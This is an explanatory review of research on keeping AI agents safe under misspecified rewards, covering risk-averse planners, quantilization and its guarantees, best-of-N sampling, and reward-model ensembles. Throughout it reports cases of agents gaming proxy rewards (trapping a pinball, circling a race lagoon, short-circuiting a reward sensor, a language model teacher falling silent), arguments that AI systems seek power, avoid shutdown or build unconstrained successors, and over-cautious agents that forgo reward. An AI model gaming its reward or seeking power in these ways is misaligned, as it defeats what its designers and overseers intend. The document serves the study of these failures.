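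Agents that averaged over the 2,000 networks drove at full speed nearly all the time. The training data clearly showed that speed is rewarded but contained no evidence that a collision on the road is harmful. The more risk-averse agents drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds. Some of the networks had extended the penalty for collisions in a ditch to collisions on the road, and a risk-averse planner gives these networks more weight because they predict lower reward for a collision.

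Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, tested a similar idea in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. They trained an ensemble of models to predict what an expert driver would do, using recorded driving from one simulated town. They then tested it on roundabouts, hills and turns that were not right angles, all of which were missing from that town. The ensemble's uncertainty is about the expert's behaviour rather than a reward, but the planner uses each model's log-likelihood, a measure of how expert-like a route looks, much as it would use a reward. It can rank routes by their lowest log-likelihood across the models or by an average.

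| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Most favourable model | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Average of the models | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Least favourable model | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The figures are the shares of trips completed without an accident or traffic violation, out of 70, 40 and 50 trips. The gain on roundabouts is well outside the margin of error, but the gain on unusual turns is not. Even the most cautious planner failed on more than half of the roundabout trips.

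Averaging did about as well as taking the worst case, which seems to conflict with the result that averaging a reward ignores uncertainty. The explanation is probably that the planner averaged the logarithms of the likelihoods. Suppose three models give one route likelihoods of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001, and give another route 0.3 each. The ordinary average favours the first route, 0.60 to 0.30. Averaging the logarithms ranks routes by their geometric mean, which favours the second, 0.30 to 0.09. A route gets a very low score if any one model gives it a likelihood near zero, so taking logarithms already makes the planner cautious. This is the earlier argument that an ordinary planner will be careful if the reward reflects how bad the worst outcome is.

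Unlike in Lavaland, the car in this test could not avoid everything unfamiliar, because stopping before the roundabout would have meant failing the trip. Filos and colleagues also recorded the ensemble's disagreement four seconds before each of 50 crashes and found that it gave useful warning, while a single model's likelihood did not. *SAFE-CHEM*, published in August 2026, applies the approach to laboratory robots. It trains several copies of a robot's policy on expert demonstrations, on the hypothesis that the copies will disagree more as the robot moves further from what the expert showed.

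### The cost of avoiding good surprises

A robot is equally uncertain about a new terrain whether it is lava or a pot of gold, so a planner that avoids one will also avoid the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and expect robots to need to ask their designers further questions.

How much a robot loses by avoiding unfamiliar terrain depends on what that terrain contains. Suppose entering unfamiliar terrain loses 100 points if it is lava and gains 10 if it is gold. Avoiding all unfamiliar terrain is then better on average only if more than one in eleven of the new terrains is lava. In Lavaland, every unfamiliar cell was deadly, so a robot that refused to enter anything new would have had a perfect record, and the test could not penalise excessive caution.

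Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, criticise worst-case planning on these grounds. A car should treat a strange object on the road as a hazard, they argue, but a vacuum cleaner need not worry much about a strange pattern on the floor. They let the designer choose a position between the two extremes by maximising

λ × (mean score) + (1 − λ) × (conditional value at risk of the score)

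The planner optimizes only the mean when λ = 1 and only the worst fraction of the posterior when λ = 0. In one test, factory machines may break down if nobody replaces their parts. The cost of not replacing parts is low on average but has a long tail that grows with the machine's age. At λ = 1 the planner never replaced parts, while at λ = 0 it always replaced them in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Intermediate values of λ slightly reduced average reward but greatly improved the worst cases.

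The other test resembles Lavaland. A robot watches one demonstration that crosses only white cells, then must find its way from a corner where the shortest route crosses red ones. The demonstration suggests that red is worse than white but not by how much. The robot's behavior depended on the reference point. The cautious planner kept off the red cells when the score was the robot's reward minus the demonstrator's, because the demonstrator had never entered a red cell and the comparison therefore made any red cell look risky. When the score was the robot's reward alone, even the planner with λ = 0 took a shortcut through red, because white cells probably had negative reward too and the detour crossed more of them.

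In this test, Brown and colleagues scored each planner on 2,000 rewards sampled from the posterior, without choosing one as the true reward. Their results therefore show how well a planner performs under its own uncertainty, but not whether that uncertainty is correct. Their method also required a finite number of states and a known model of how actions change them. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) derived a version for continuous states and unknown dynamics.

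*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) used a known true reward to measure how much reward a robot loses by being cautious. The robot moved through a series of 12 × 12 gridworlds, in groups that each introduced new terrain features. For each group, the robot asked which of several rewards led to the best behaviour, and a program that knew the true reward answered in place of a person. While the robot was still very uncertain, the variance of its route's reward was almost half that of a planner that maximised average reward.

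That variance is calculated from the robot's own posterior, so halving it does not necessarily halve the harm. The cautious robot earned much less true reward on average during this period. It tended to stay near its starting point, a pattern Liampas calls blindness to success. The gap closed abruptly once the answers had made the robot almost certain of the true reward, which is also when the ordinary planner's behaviour became optimal. Caution could still be worthwhile if the rare bad outcomes were severe enough, but the averages do not show whether they were.

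Caution reduced reward even more in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026). Singha placed three traps in a 10 × 10 gridworld. The agent received proxy reward for entering them, although the designer wanted it to reach a goal worth 10 points. The cautious agent divided each action's estimated value by a number that grew with the disagreement among its value estimates and among simulated human raters. Over the last 100 episodes, it entered traps 274 times, compared with about 4,290 for a standard agent, a reduction of 93.6 per cent. Its average reward fell from about 166 points to 1.2.

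Most of that fall is harmless, because the standard agent's points came largely from the traps. But reaching the goal would have earned 10 points, so an average of 1.2 suggests the cautious agent seldom got there either. The traps were also present throughout training, so Singha's experiment tests whether an agent can resist a misleading reward it meets repeatedly, rather than whether it can avoid a danger it has never seen.

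### Small worlds and describable dangers

Most of these experiments used worlds far smaller than a deployed system would face, partly because the methods require so much computation. The planner in *Learning to Be Cautious* stores a separate choice for every state and evaluates its policy exactly at each round of improvement. Training the 2,000 networks for the small driving world took about 830 hours of processor time. The planner also assumes that the agent knows exactly how its actions change the world and is uncertain only about the reward. A driver meeting snow for the first time, the paper's opening example, is uncertain about both the reward and the effects of their actions.

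Two of the same researchers, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), study a larger problem in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*. A robot waters eight plants on a 10 × 10 grid and does not always see its reward, for example when the owners are away from home. It perceives the grid as layers of image-like data, with more than 10¹⁸ possible states, so it has to learn a reward model and extrapolate. This often helped the robot keep watering plants properly when it could not see its reward. In other cases the model extended a reward to situations where it did not apply, and the robot behaved badly. Mohammedalamen and Bowling report that planning against the worst networks in an ensemble made the robot cautious in those situations. This was a simulation with one simple task, but the result suggests that the method does not depend on listing every state.

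The experiments also share a more important advantage, which is that the system's candidate rewards could describe the unfamiliar danger in each test. Lava had either its own feature or its own pattern among 50 numbers, and red cells had their own feature. The robot in Liampas's gridworlds had a weight for every feature that would appear later, and each feature was set to zero until then. In the driving world, obstacles in the ditches had already lowered the reward, so the networks only had to apply the same penalty on the road. The clothing pictures looked nothing like digits, and a neural network can assign almost any reward to a picture.

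The researchers chose these features knowing what the danger would be. This is reasonable in a test of planning, but it means the successes show what happens when the hypothesis class is adequate. An engineer preparing a robot for the real world has to choose features without knowing what the robot will encounter.

The human input in these tests also favoured the planners. Programs stood in for people, answering the questions in Liampas's experiment and rating the actions in Singha's. In Lavaland, the robot assumed that Alice's mistakes followed a simple random pattern. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list studying systematic mistakes by the designer and running studies with real people as future work.

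Of these experiments, the classifier version of Lavaland comes closest to removing the advantage. When the classifier labels a lava cell as a target, Alice's written reward gives it the same value as a real target, and only the raw numbers still distinguish the two. The cautious robot had access to those numbers, but it entered lava more often than when Alice had based her reward on them directly.

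## What does quantilization guarantee, and how has it done in tests?

A cautious planner avoids a danger only if at least one of its candidate rewards penalizes it. A quantilizer instead has a single proxy reward, which may be wrong in ways nobody has thought of, and a base distribution, which is a trusted distribution of actions, such as those people take in the same task. It uses the proxy only to choose among actions that people might plausibly have taken.

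Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI, proposed quantilization in 2016. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of a system whose task is to win money on the stock market. If the proxy counts only the money, a system that maximises it may crash the market. Human traders hardly ever cause crashes, so a system that picks from the more profitable actions traders take is unlikely to cause one either.

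### How a quantilizer chooses

A q-quantilizer ranks actions from best to worst by proxy reward. It keeps the top actions whose base probabilities add up to q, then samples one in proportion to those probabilities. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it comes closer to always taking the highest-scoring action the base distribution can produce.

Suppose people choose among four routes, and the proxy happens to give a very high score to crossing lava.

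| Route | Proxy reward | Probability that people choose it | Probability under a 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across lava | 50 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Back lane | 8 | 0.0799 | 0.799 |
| Main path | 6 | 0.42 | 0.2 |
| Long detour | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |

The top tenth consists of the lava crossing, the back lane and enough of the main path to make up the rest. A maximiser would cross the lava every time, whereas the quantilizer crosses it once in a thousand choices. The quantilizer's average proxy reward is 7.6, compared with 5.2 for people.

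Write D(a) for the base probability of an action and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Actions inside the top fraction have Q(a) = D(a)/q, the action on the boundary has less than that, and all others have zero. Let C(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning the amount by which the proxy overestimates its true reward, and suppose that this is never negative. Two lines then give the guarantee:

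Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q for every action a

E_Q[C] = Σ Q(a) C(a) ≤ Σ D(a) C(a) / q = E_D[C] / q

A q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to take any given action as the base distribution, so its average hidden cost is at most 1/q times as high. If crossing the lava is really worth −100, its hidden cost is 150. The average hidden cost is then 0.015 for people and 0.15 for the 0.1-quantilizer, which is the maximum tenfold increase.

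The first line also limits the probability of a disaster. If people cause a disaster in 1 of every million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one in at most 1 of every 10,000. At that maximum rate, the probability of at least one disaster in 1,000 independent decisions is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent.

The proof requires no posterior and no assumption about what the disaster is. Nobody needs to have anticipated lava or given the system a feature that could represent it. Quantilization therefore covers errors that the planners in Lavaland could have handled only with an adequate hypothesis class. However, it requires a base distribution in which disasters are rare, and the guarantee weakens as disasters become more common in that distribution.

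### When quantilization is the best strategy

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compares quantilization's guarantee with those of two simpler strategies, imitating people and maximising the proxy. Carey writes the true reward as the proxy plus a hidden reward, which is negative where the proxy overestimates the true reward. The hidden reward can be anything, as long as its average over people's demonstrations is at least −k. The idea is that a teacher may leave something out of the written reward but then has to show it in the demonstrations. Each strategy's guarantee is its average true reward under the worst hidden reward that meets this condition.

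If the hidden reward is never positive, a quantilizer is guaranteed at least

(average proxy reward of the top fraction q) − k/q

A smaller q raises the first term but makes the second worse. Suppose the demonstrations' proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and k = 0.05. Imitation (q = 1) guarantees 4.95. The best choice is q = 0.1, which guarantees 9. At q = 0.01 the guarantee is back to 4.95, and at q = 0.001 it is −40. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems in AI safety, describes q as a knob. Turning it down seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. An engineer who watches only the proxy sees the first term improve as q shrinks but can't see the second getting worse. To set q well, the engineer needs an estimate of k, the average harm that the proxy misses in ordinary human behaviour.

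Taylor proved that, for hidden rewards that are never positive, no strategy has a better guarantee than a quantilizer with the right q. Carey extends this to hidden rewards with any upper limit c, but the guarantee then falls by (1 − q)c/q because good and bad hidden rewards can cancel out in the demonstrations. Suppose the hidden reward is −90 for the top tenth of demonstrations and +10 for the rest. The average is zero, but a 0.1-quantilizer copies only the top tenth and loses 90. This loss can be arbitrarily large if the hidden reward has no upper limit.

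Other strategies have better guarantees in other cases:

- **The hidden reward has a lower limit but no upper one.** If no action can be worse than the proxy indicates by more than c, maximising the proxy loses at most c and imitation loses at most k. One of these two always has the best guarantee, and a quantilizer's is no better.
- **The hidden reward has no limits.** Only imitation has any guarantee. Every other strategy takes some action more often than people do, and the hidden harm could be concentrated there.

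Quantilization thus suits tasks where the things the proxy reward leaves out are mostly harms. It is less suited to tasks where people's ordinary behaviour does a lot of good that the proxy ignores, because selecting for a high proxy score may remove that behaviour.

Carey also shows that some common compromises between imitation and optimisation have no guarantee. Many algorithms maximise a weighted sum of the proxy reward and a score for resembling the demonstrations. With a continuous range of actions, such an algorithm picks a single action, which has zero probability under the base distribution. All of the hidden harm could lie on that action without changing the demonstrations' average harm. The quantilizer avoids this by choosing its action at random.

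### Three games with misleading scores

Carey tested quantilizers on three standard tasks, each with a misleading proxy reward. In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to travel forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded it for how far it leaned forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the ordinary game score, but Carey assumed the designer would dislike the trick of trapping the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely.

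The demonstrations were 901 human attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 games of pinball. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward, kept the top fraction and trained a neural network to imitate them. Carey compared the quantilizer with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learner that maximised the proxy.

The reinforcement learner exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without crossing the finish line, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the reinforcement learner in every task, including Mountain Car and Hopper, where the theory gives no guarantee because the hidden reward has no upper limit.

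The quantilizers did much less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation, but those with larger fractions barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, so a designer would have done better to ignore the proxy. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is true of the reinforcement learner but not of imitation.

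The results also don't match the theory, under which quantilization should have done best in Video Pinball, the only one of the three tasks with a guarantee. Carey points out that the guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, whereas these networks only approximated one from a sample of demonstrations. The number of demonstrations may partly explain the pattern, since the top 1 per cent of the data is about 38 attempts in Hopper but only about four games in Video Pinball, which gives a network very little to learn from. Human players who leaned further forward in Hopper also tended to do better, so the proxy was a useful guide within the range of human behaviour.

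### Gridworlds with a faulty reward sensor

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study an agent whose observed reward is wrong in a few states. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. They first prove that if any kind of error is possible, no agent can do well, because the readings then carry no information about the true reward.

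An agent that maximises expected true reward under a prior over possible faults can miss out on nearly all the reward it could have earned, even if only a few states are faulty, good states are plentiful, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. It settles on the reward reading it considers most promising, which may come from a faulty state. The agent's hypotheses describe the environment correctly, so the failure comes from the Bayesian approach itself.

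The quantilizer visits every state, picks one at random from those with a reward reading above a threshold, and stays there. Its base distribution is in effect uniform over states. If at most 0.1 per cent of states have faulty readings and the threshold is set accordingly, the agent's average loss is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Whether randomness helps depends on what the agent randomizes over, so choosing a base distribution includes choosing whether to count actions or states as the options. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 actions lead to a faulty one. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and sometimes a random one will nearly always end up in the faulty state. A quantilizer that draws from the two states instead of the hundred actions has an even chance of avoiding it.

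The experiment used a 5 × 5 grid with one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 and one faulty tile that gave a reading of 1 but was really worth 0. Empty tiles were worth 0.1. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. The table gives the average true reward of a standard reinforcement learner (Q-learning) and of quantilizers at three different thresholds.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
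|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

With four goal tiles, an exact quantilizer picks the faulty tile one time in five and should average 0.72, which is close to what the agents earned. With one goal tile it should average 0.45, but the agents earned less than that, and much less at the higher thresholds. Results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.45, because an agent that draws a goal tile keeps doing well, while one that draws the faulty tile stays there and earns almost nothing. That is a good result if a bad run only wastes time, but one bad run in five is far too many if a bad run is a catastrophe. In that case, an agent that has to visit every state first may not even survive the exploration.

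Everitt and colleagues also define a quantilizer for environments where staying in one place earns nothing. It chooses among policies that collect their reward from different sets of states, so that a single faulty state can't supply the reward for all of them. They say this version is impractical because the agent would have to estimate the value of every policy.

### Best-of-N has nearly the same guarantee

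Developers of language models already use a close relative of quantilization. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. An answer can win only if it is among the N that the model wrote, and the probability of that is at most N times its probability in a single attempt:

P(best-of-N returns a) ≤ N × D(a)

Best-of-N sampling makes any answer at most N times as likely as it is in a single sample. A quantilizer with q = 1/N has the same limit, so the same bound on hidden harm applies. If the model writes a disastrous answer once in a million attempts, best-of-100 returns one at most once in 10,000.

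An exact quantilizer gets slightly higher proxy scores than best-of-N at the same limit. If no two answers have the same proxy score, a 0.01-quantilizer's answer beats 99.5 per cent of the model's ordinary answers on average, compared with 99.0 per cent for best-of-100. But exact quantilization requires the cutoff score for the top 1 per cent of answers, whereas best-of-N requires only N sampled answers.

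*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduces a gentler version of best-of-N. It also draws N answers, but picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λr), where r is the answer's proxy score. With λ = 0, every candidate is equally likely, which is the same as using the base model. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. The limit of N × D(a) holds for any λ, because the chosen answer must still be one of the N drawn.

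The limit works well for rare disasters but is much less informative about errors that are common among high-scoring answers. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, as N grows, the average true reward of best-of-N either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. In the typical bad case it rises at first, because higher scores usually mean better answers, and then falls as the selection increasingly favours answers whose scores are too high.

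One of their experiments shows what causes the turn. They generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt with Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, and made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. Even when this affected only the top 5 per cent, soft selection with a well-chosen λ yielded about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from around N = 50. At N = 50, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one candidate comes from the faulty 5 per cent, and ordinary best-of-N always picks such a candidate if there is one.

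In a more realistic experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used a reward model trained on human preferences as the true reward. They trained much smaller reward models on its judgements, in some cases after flipping a quarter of the labels, and used the smaller models to select among 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where the true reward rose and then fell, soft selection with the right λ reached the peak without the later decline. Where the small model disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the small model, because selecting with it lowered the true reward.

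Their algorithm needs true scores for a sample of answers to find the right setting. These scores could come from a stronger reward model that takes more compute to run, and they replace the estimate of k in Carey's guarantee. The setting works for prompts like those in the sample, but there is no reason to expect the same setting to be best for unfamiliar prompts. The limit of N × D(a) also holds for unfamiliar prompts, provided the base model remains safe on them.

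### Many decisions in a row

The guarantee covers one decision, but deployed systems make many. MIRI reports Taylor's own finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10 per cent over 1,000 decisions and 63 per cent over 10,000.

The guarantee is weaker for disasters that take several steps. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, and people take each one once in a thousand times. People then cause the disaster once in a billion attempts. A 0.01-quantilizer that chooses afresh at every step can make each action 100 times more likely, which raises the probability of all three to one in a thousand, a million times the human rate.

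A natural response is to quantilize over whole plans. If the quantilizer ranks plans and picks one from the top hundredth, the three-step disaster is at most 100 times as likely as it is among people, which puts its probability at no more than one in ten million. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version of this for environments with a finite number of states, where an unknown penalty is added to the reward as the agent moves from state to state. Its algorithm computes the best policy in polynomial time, so quantilizing in these environments is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

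Quantilizing whole plans doesn't remove the risk of single-step disasters, which accumulates over a plan. If people cause a disaster in one of every million decisions, about 0.1 per cent of their 1,000-step plans contain one, and a 0.01-quantilizer can raise that to 10 per cent. Quantilizing whole plans also selects much less strongly than quantilizing each step. Choosing from the best hundredth of human plans gives a plan that about one person in a hundred would have matched, however long the task is.

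### The cost in capability

The limit applies to excellent actions as much as to terrible ones. If a brilliant solution has a base probability of one in a billion, a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a one in ten million chance of choosing it on each attempt. This is a severe restriction for people who want AI systems to do things humans can't.

How much performance a quantilizer gives up depends on the task. Everitt and colleagues discuss a boat-racing game in which a reinforcement learner circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and never finished the race. Circling scored only about 20 per cent more than winning, so a quantilizer could accept the lower score and choose among many winning strategies. If a task only requires doing as well as the best human in a hundred, the restriction may reduce performance very little. Taylor also suggested a quantilizer that limits its impact only in some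 domains, so that it could pursue its main goal more freely.

A related objection is that a quantilizer is little more than an optimiser limited to short outputs. Compare a q-quantilizer with an optimiser that can choose any plan it can describe in n bits, where q is about 2⁻ⁿ. If the base distribution favours plans with short descriptions, each n-bit plan has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ or more, so every plan in the quantilizer's top fraction scores about as well as the best n-bit plan, or better. Conversely, a numbered list of about 2ⁿ random plans will typically include one from the top fraction, and the optimiser can specify that plan by its number, which takes about n bits. The two systems therefore achieve similar proxy scores, so doubts about whether restricting an AI's output to a few bits makes it safe also apply to quantilizers.

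The argument is sound about proxy scores, but the case for quantilizers depends on harms that the score doesn't measure. An optimiser always picks its highest-scoring plan, so if that plan is disastrous, disaster is certain. A quantilizer picks the same plan with at most 1/q times its probability under the base distribution. This may still be a high probability when the base distribution consists of short computer programs, because a dangerous plan can have a short description. When it consists of human behaviour, the probability can be low even for a plan that is easy to describe, because people may almost never carry it out.

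### Seeking power and building successors

Some researchers worry that capable AI systems will try to gain resources and avoid being shut down, because doing so is useful for almost any goal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that this tendency doesn't depend on perfect optimisation. Their simplest example is the video game Pac-Man, where the player can die immediately or survive and later reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign three different values to these three outcomes. Death has the highest value in two of them, and the cherry or the apple does in the other four, so a player that picks the best outcome usually has to stay alive first.

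Similar results have been proved for many other decision rules, including quantilizers. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reaches the same conclusion for agents that pick at random from the options above some threshold.

These results are weaker evidence against quantilizers than they first appear. Turner and Tadepalli prove their result for quantilizers only with a uniform base distribution, and conjecture that it extends further. By their definition, even an agent that picks outcomes entirely at random has the tendency, because two of the three outcomes involve survival. If the base distribution is human behaviour in which seizing control has a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 seizes control with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, whatever the reward.

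A quantilizer could also hand its task to a system without such limits. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will rarely build a maximiser, because doing so would score well but is a bizarre action under the base distribution. But *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents. Which view is right depends on whose actions make up the base distribution. Running an optimisation program is an everyday action for a software engineer, so the limit would do little to suppress it.

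### Learned base distributions

All of these replies assume that the base distribution is what people really do. Nobody has that distribution in practice, so developers train a model to imitate recorded human behaviour, and the quantilizer draws from the model.

Quantilization can amplify an imitator's mistakes. Suppose the imitator assigns probability 0.999 to the action a person would take and 0.001 to errors. If the proxy scores the errors above that action, a 0.01-quantilizer picks an error 10 per cent of the time. An accurate imitator may also leave the quantilizer little to choose from, because in many situations a person would do only one thing.

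Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this problem is most serious for ideal imitators. They study a common way of training language models, in which the model learns to earn reward while staying close to a base model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Quantilization is similar because it also limits this divergence. A q-quantilizer's KL divergence from its base distribution is at most ln(1/q), or about 4.6 for q = 0.01.

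The Bayesian imitator in their theorem keeps a probability distribution over programs that could have produced the demonstrators' behaviour, and gives shorter programs more weight. Any of these programs can be modified to start maximising the proxy reward once some simple event happens for the first time. If the added instruction takes 20 bits, the modified program starts with at least about a millionth of the original's weight. Both programs predict the same behaviour until the event, so no amount of earlier data can distinguish them. The lava problem is similar, but there the uncertainty is about people's reward rather than their behaviour.

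When the event happens, the imitator therefore assigns a probability of about one in a million to near-optimal pursuit of the proxy, even if the people it imitates would never behave that way. A reinforcement learner with a large enough divergence allowance can wait for the event and then switch to pursuing the proxy. More training data helps very little. As the data grows, some simple events occur for the first time, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

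A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses one whole plan can raise the switch's probability from one in a million to at most 1 in 10,000, which is still fairly low. If q is one in a million, the limit rises to 1, so it no longer rules out the switch. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses again at each step can multiply the probability by 100 several times.

Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea on Mixtral, an open language model, which played both a teacher and a student in a written conversation. They trained the teacher to make the student's replies sound positive, as rated by a separate sentiment model, and limited the teacher's total divergence from the original Mixtral to 10 or 20 over the conversation. A quantilizer that picked from the top 1 in 22,000 conversations would have a divergence of 10.

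The trained teacher mostly stopped talking. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half a point, so a long exchange of silences reliably earned reward. Silence was unlikely under the original model at first, but once the transcript contained a few silences, that model predicted more of them. The teacher therefore used most of its allowance on the first few silences and almost none on the rest. With the larger allowance, longer conversations had a larger share of empty messages. An automated judge preferred the original model's conversations to the trained teacher's 85 per cent of the time with the smaller allowance and 89 per cent with the larger one.

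Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. If they are right, the teacher in the experiment stayed within 10 of the imitator while moving further than that from the people the imitator copied. The experiment used a reinforcement learner rather than a quantilizer, and the teacher's silence was unpleasant but not catastrophic. Cohen and colleagues consider their systems too weak to confirm the theorem directly, but the result shows selection pushing an imitator into simple behaviour that its demonstrators would avoid.

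The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible account of the demonstrators. Suppose one account predicts left with probability 0.9 and right with 0.1, and another predicts 0.6 and 0.4. The pessimistic imitator goes left with probability 0.6, goes right with probability 0.1, and asks for help with the remaining 0.3. If the correct account is among the plausible ones, no action gets more probability than the demonstrators would give it. A limit set relative to this imitator therefore also holds relative to the demonstrators.

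This restores the guarantee by bringing back an assumption that quantilization was meant to avoid. The system again needs a posterior, now over accounts of human behaviour, that includes the correct account. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that its members cover all the important possibilities.

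## Do uncertainty penalties stop language models from exploiting their reward models?

A quantilizer limits how hard a system selects for a high proxy score, whether or not the score is reliable. An uncertainty penalty is supposed to lower the score only where the reward model is likely to be wrong. To apply one, developers need to know how reliable each score is, but an ordinary reward model outputs only a single number. Hahami and colleagues note that this number carries no principled notion of uncertainty.

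### How selection leaves the training data behind

Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. People mark the better answer in each pair, and the model learns scores that make those choices probable under the Boltzmann formula. The scores are fairly accurate for answers like the ones people compared, but strong selection for high scores favours answers whose scores are too high, as the best-of-N experiments showed.

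*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. A user asks for a company that gives back to the community, and a language model that has trained for too long against a small reward model replies with a loop of phrases about ensuring integrity and quality. The small reward model scores the reply at 7.1, while a much larger one, which stands in for human judgement, scores it at −0.9.

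The KL divergence from the starting model measures how far selection has shifted the distribution of answers. For best-of-N it is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 3.2 for N = 64 and 5.2 for N = 512. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights and usually produces a much larger divergence. Developers therefore subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward during training. This slows the divergence's growth, but it penalises a shift towards better answers as much as an equal shift towards faulty ones.

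An ensemble might distinguish the two. Where the training pairs settle which answer is better, separately trained reward models have to agree. Elsewhere, their scores depend partly on accidents of training, such as each model's random starting weights. Suppose five reward models give a sound answer scores of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.8, and give an off-topic one 3.0, 0.5, −0.5, 0.2 and −0.2. A developer who had only the first model would pick the off-topic answer. The averages are 1.0 and 0.6, so averaging the scores is enough to favour the sound answer. But if the first model had given the off-topic answer 6.0, that answer would average 1.2 and win. Subtracting one standard deviation from each average would lower it to −1.2, against 0.86 for the sound answer.

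Averaging an ensemble's scores can therefore cancel some errors, and penalizing disagreement can remove some that averaging leaves. Neither method corrects the error when all five models score a bad answer at 2.0.

### The first ensembles

Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving tried ensembles of language reward models in 2022, with disappointing results. According to *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because all started from the same pretrained language model. A model learns from general text during pretraining, its long first stage of training, and fine-tuning on human judgements adds comparatively little.

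Thomas Coste and colleagues were more optimistic in 2023. In their artificial setup, a large "gold" reward model replaced the human raters. It labelled the data for smaller reward models and could also score any answer they selected, so the researchers always knew the true reward. Ensembles of the smaller models effectively reduced over-optimisation, whether the researchers used the mean score, used the lowest score or penalised disagreement.

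Using a gold model in place of human raters is convenient, but it leaves out errors in human judgment, because whatever the gold model prefers is correct by definition. If human raters slightly favor long answers, every reward model trained on their choices may learn the same bias, and an experiment without human raters can't reveal that.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion directly, using human judgements. They pretrained five copies of T5, a language model, from scratch, varying only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds to produce 25 reward models. They did this at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and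 writing news summaries that are faithful to the article.

On held-out data similar to their training data, the 25 models performed almost equally well. The largest ones agreed with human choices between summaries 71.4 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. The models differed more once summaries were optimised against them. When one model was used to pick the best of 64 summaries, the improvement measured by other models with the same pretraining was 89 per cent of that measured by the first. For models with different pretraining, it was only 76 per cent. When picking the best of 16, two models chose the same summary 57 per cent of the time if they shared pretraining and 40 per cent if they did not. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement further.

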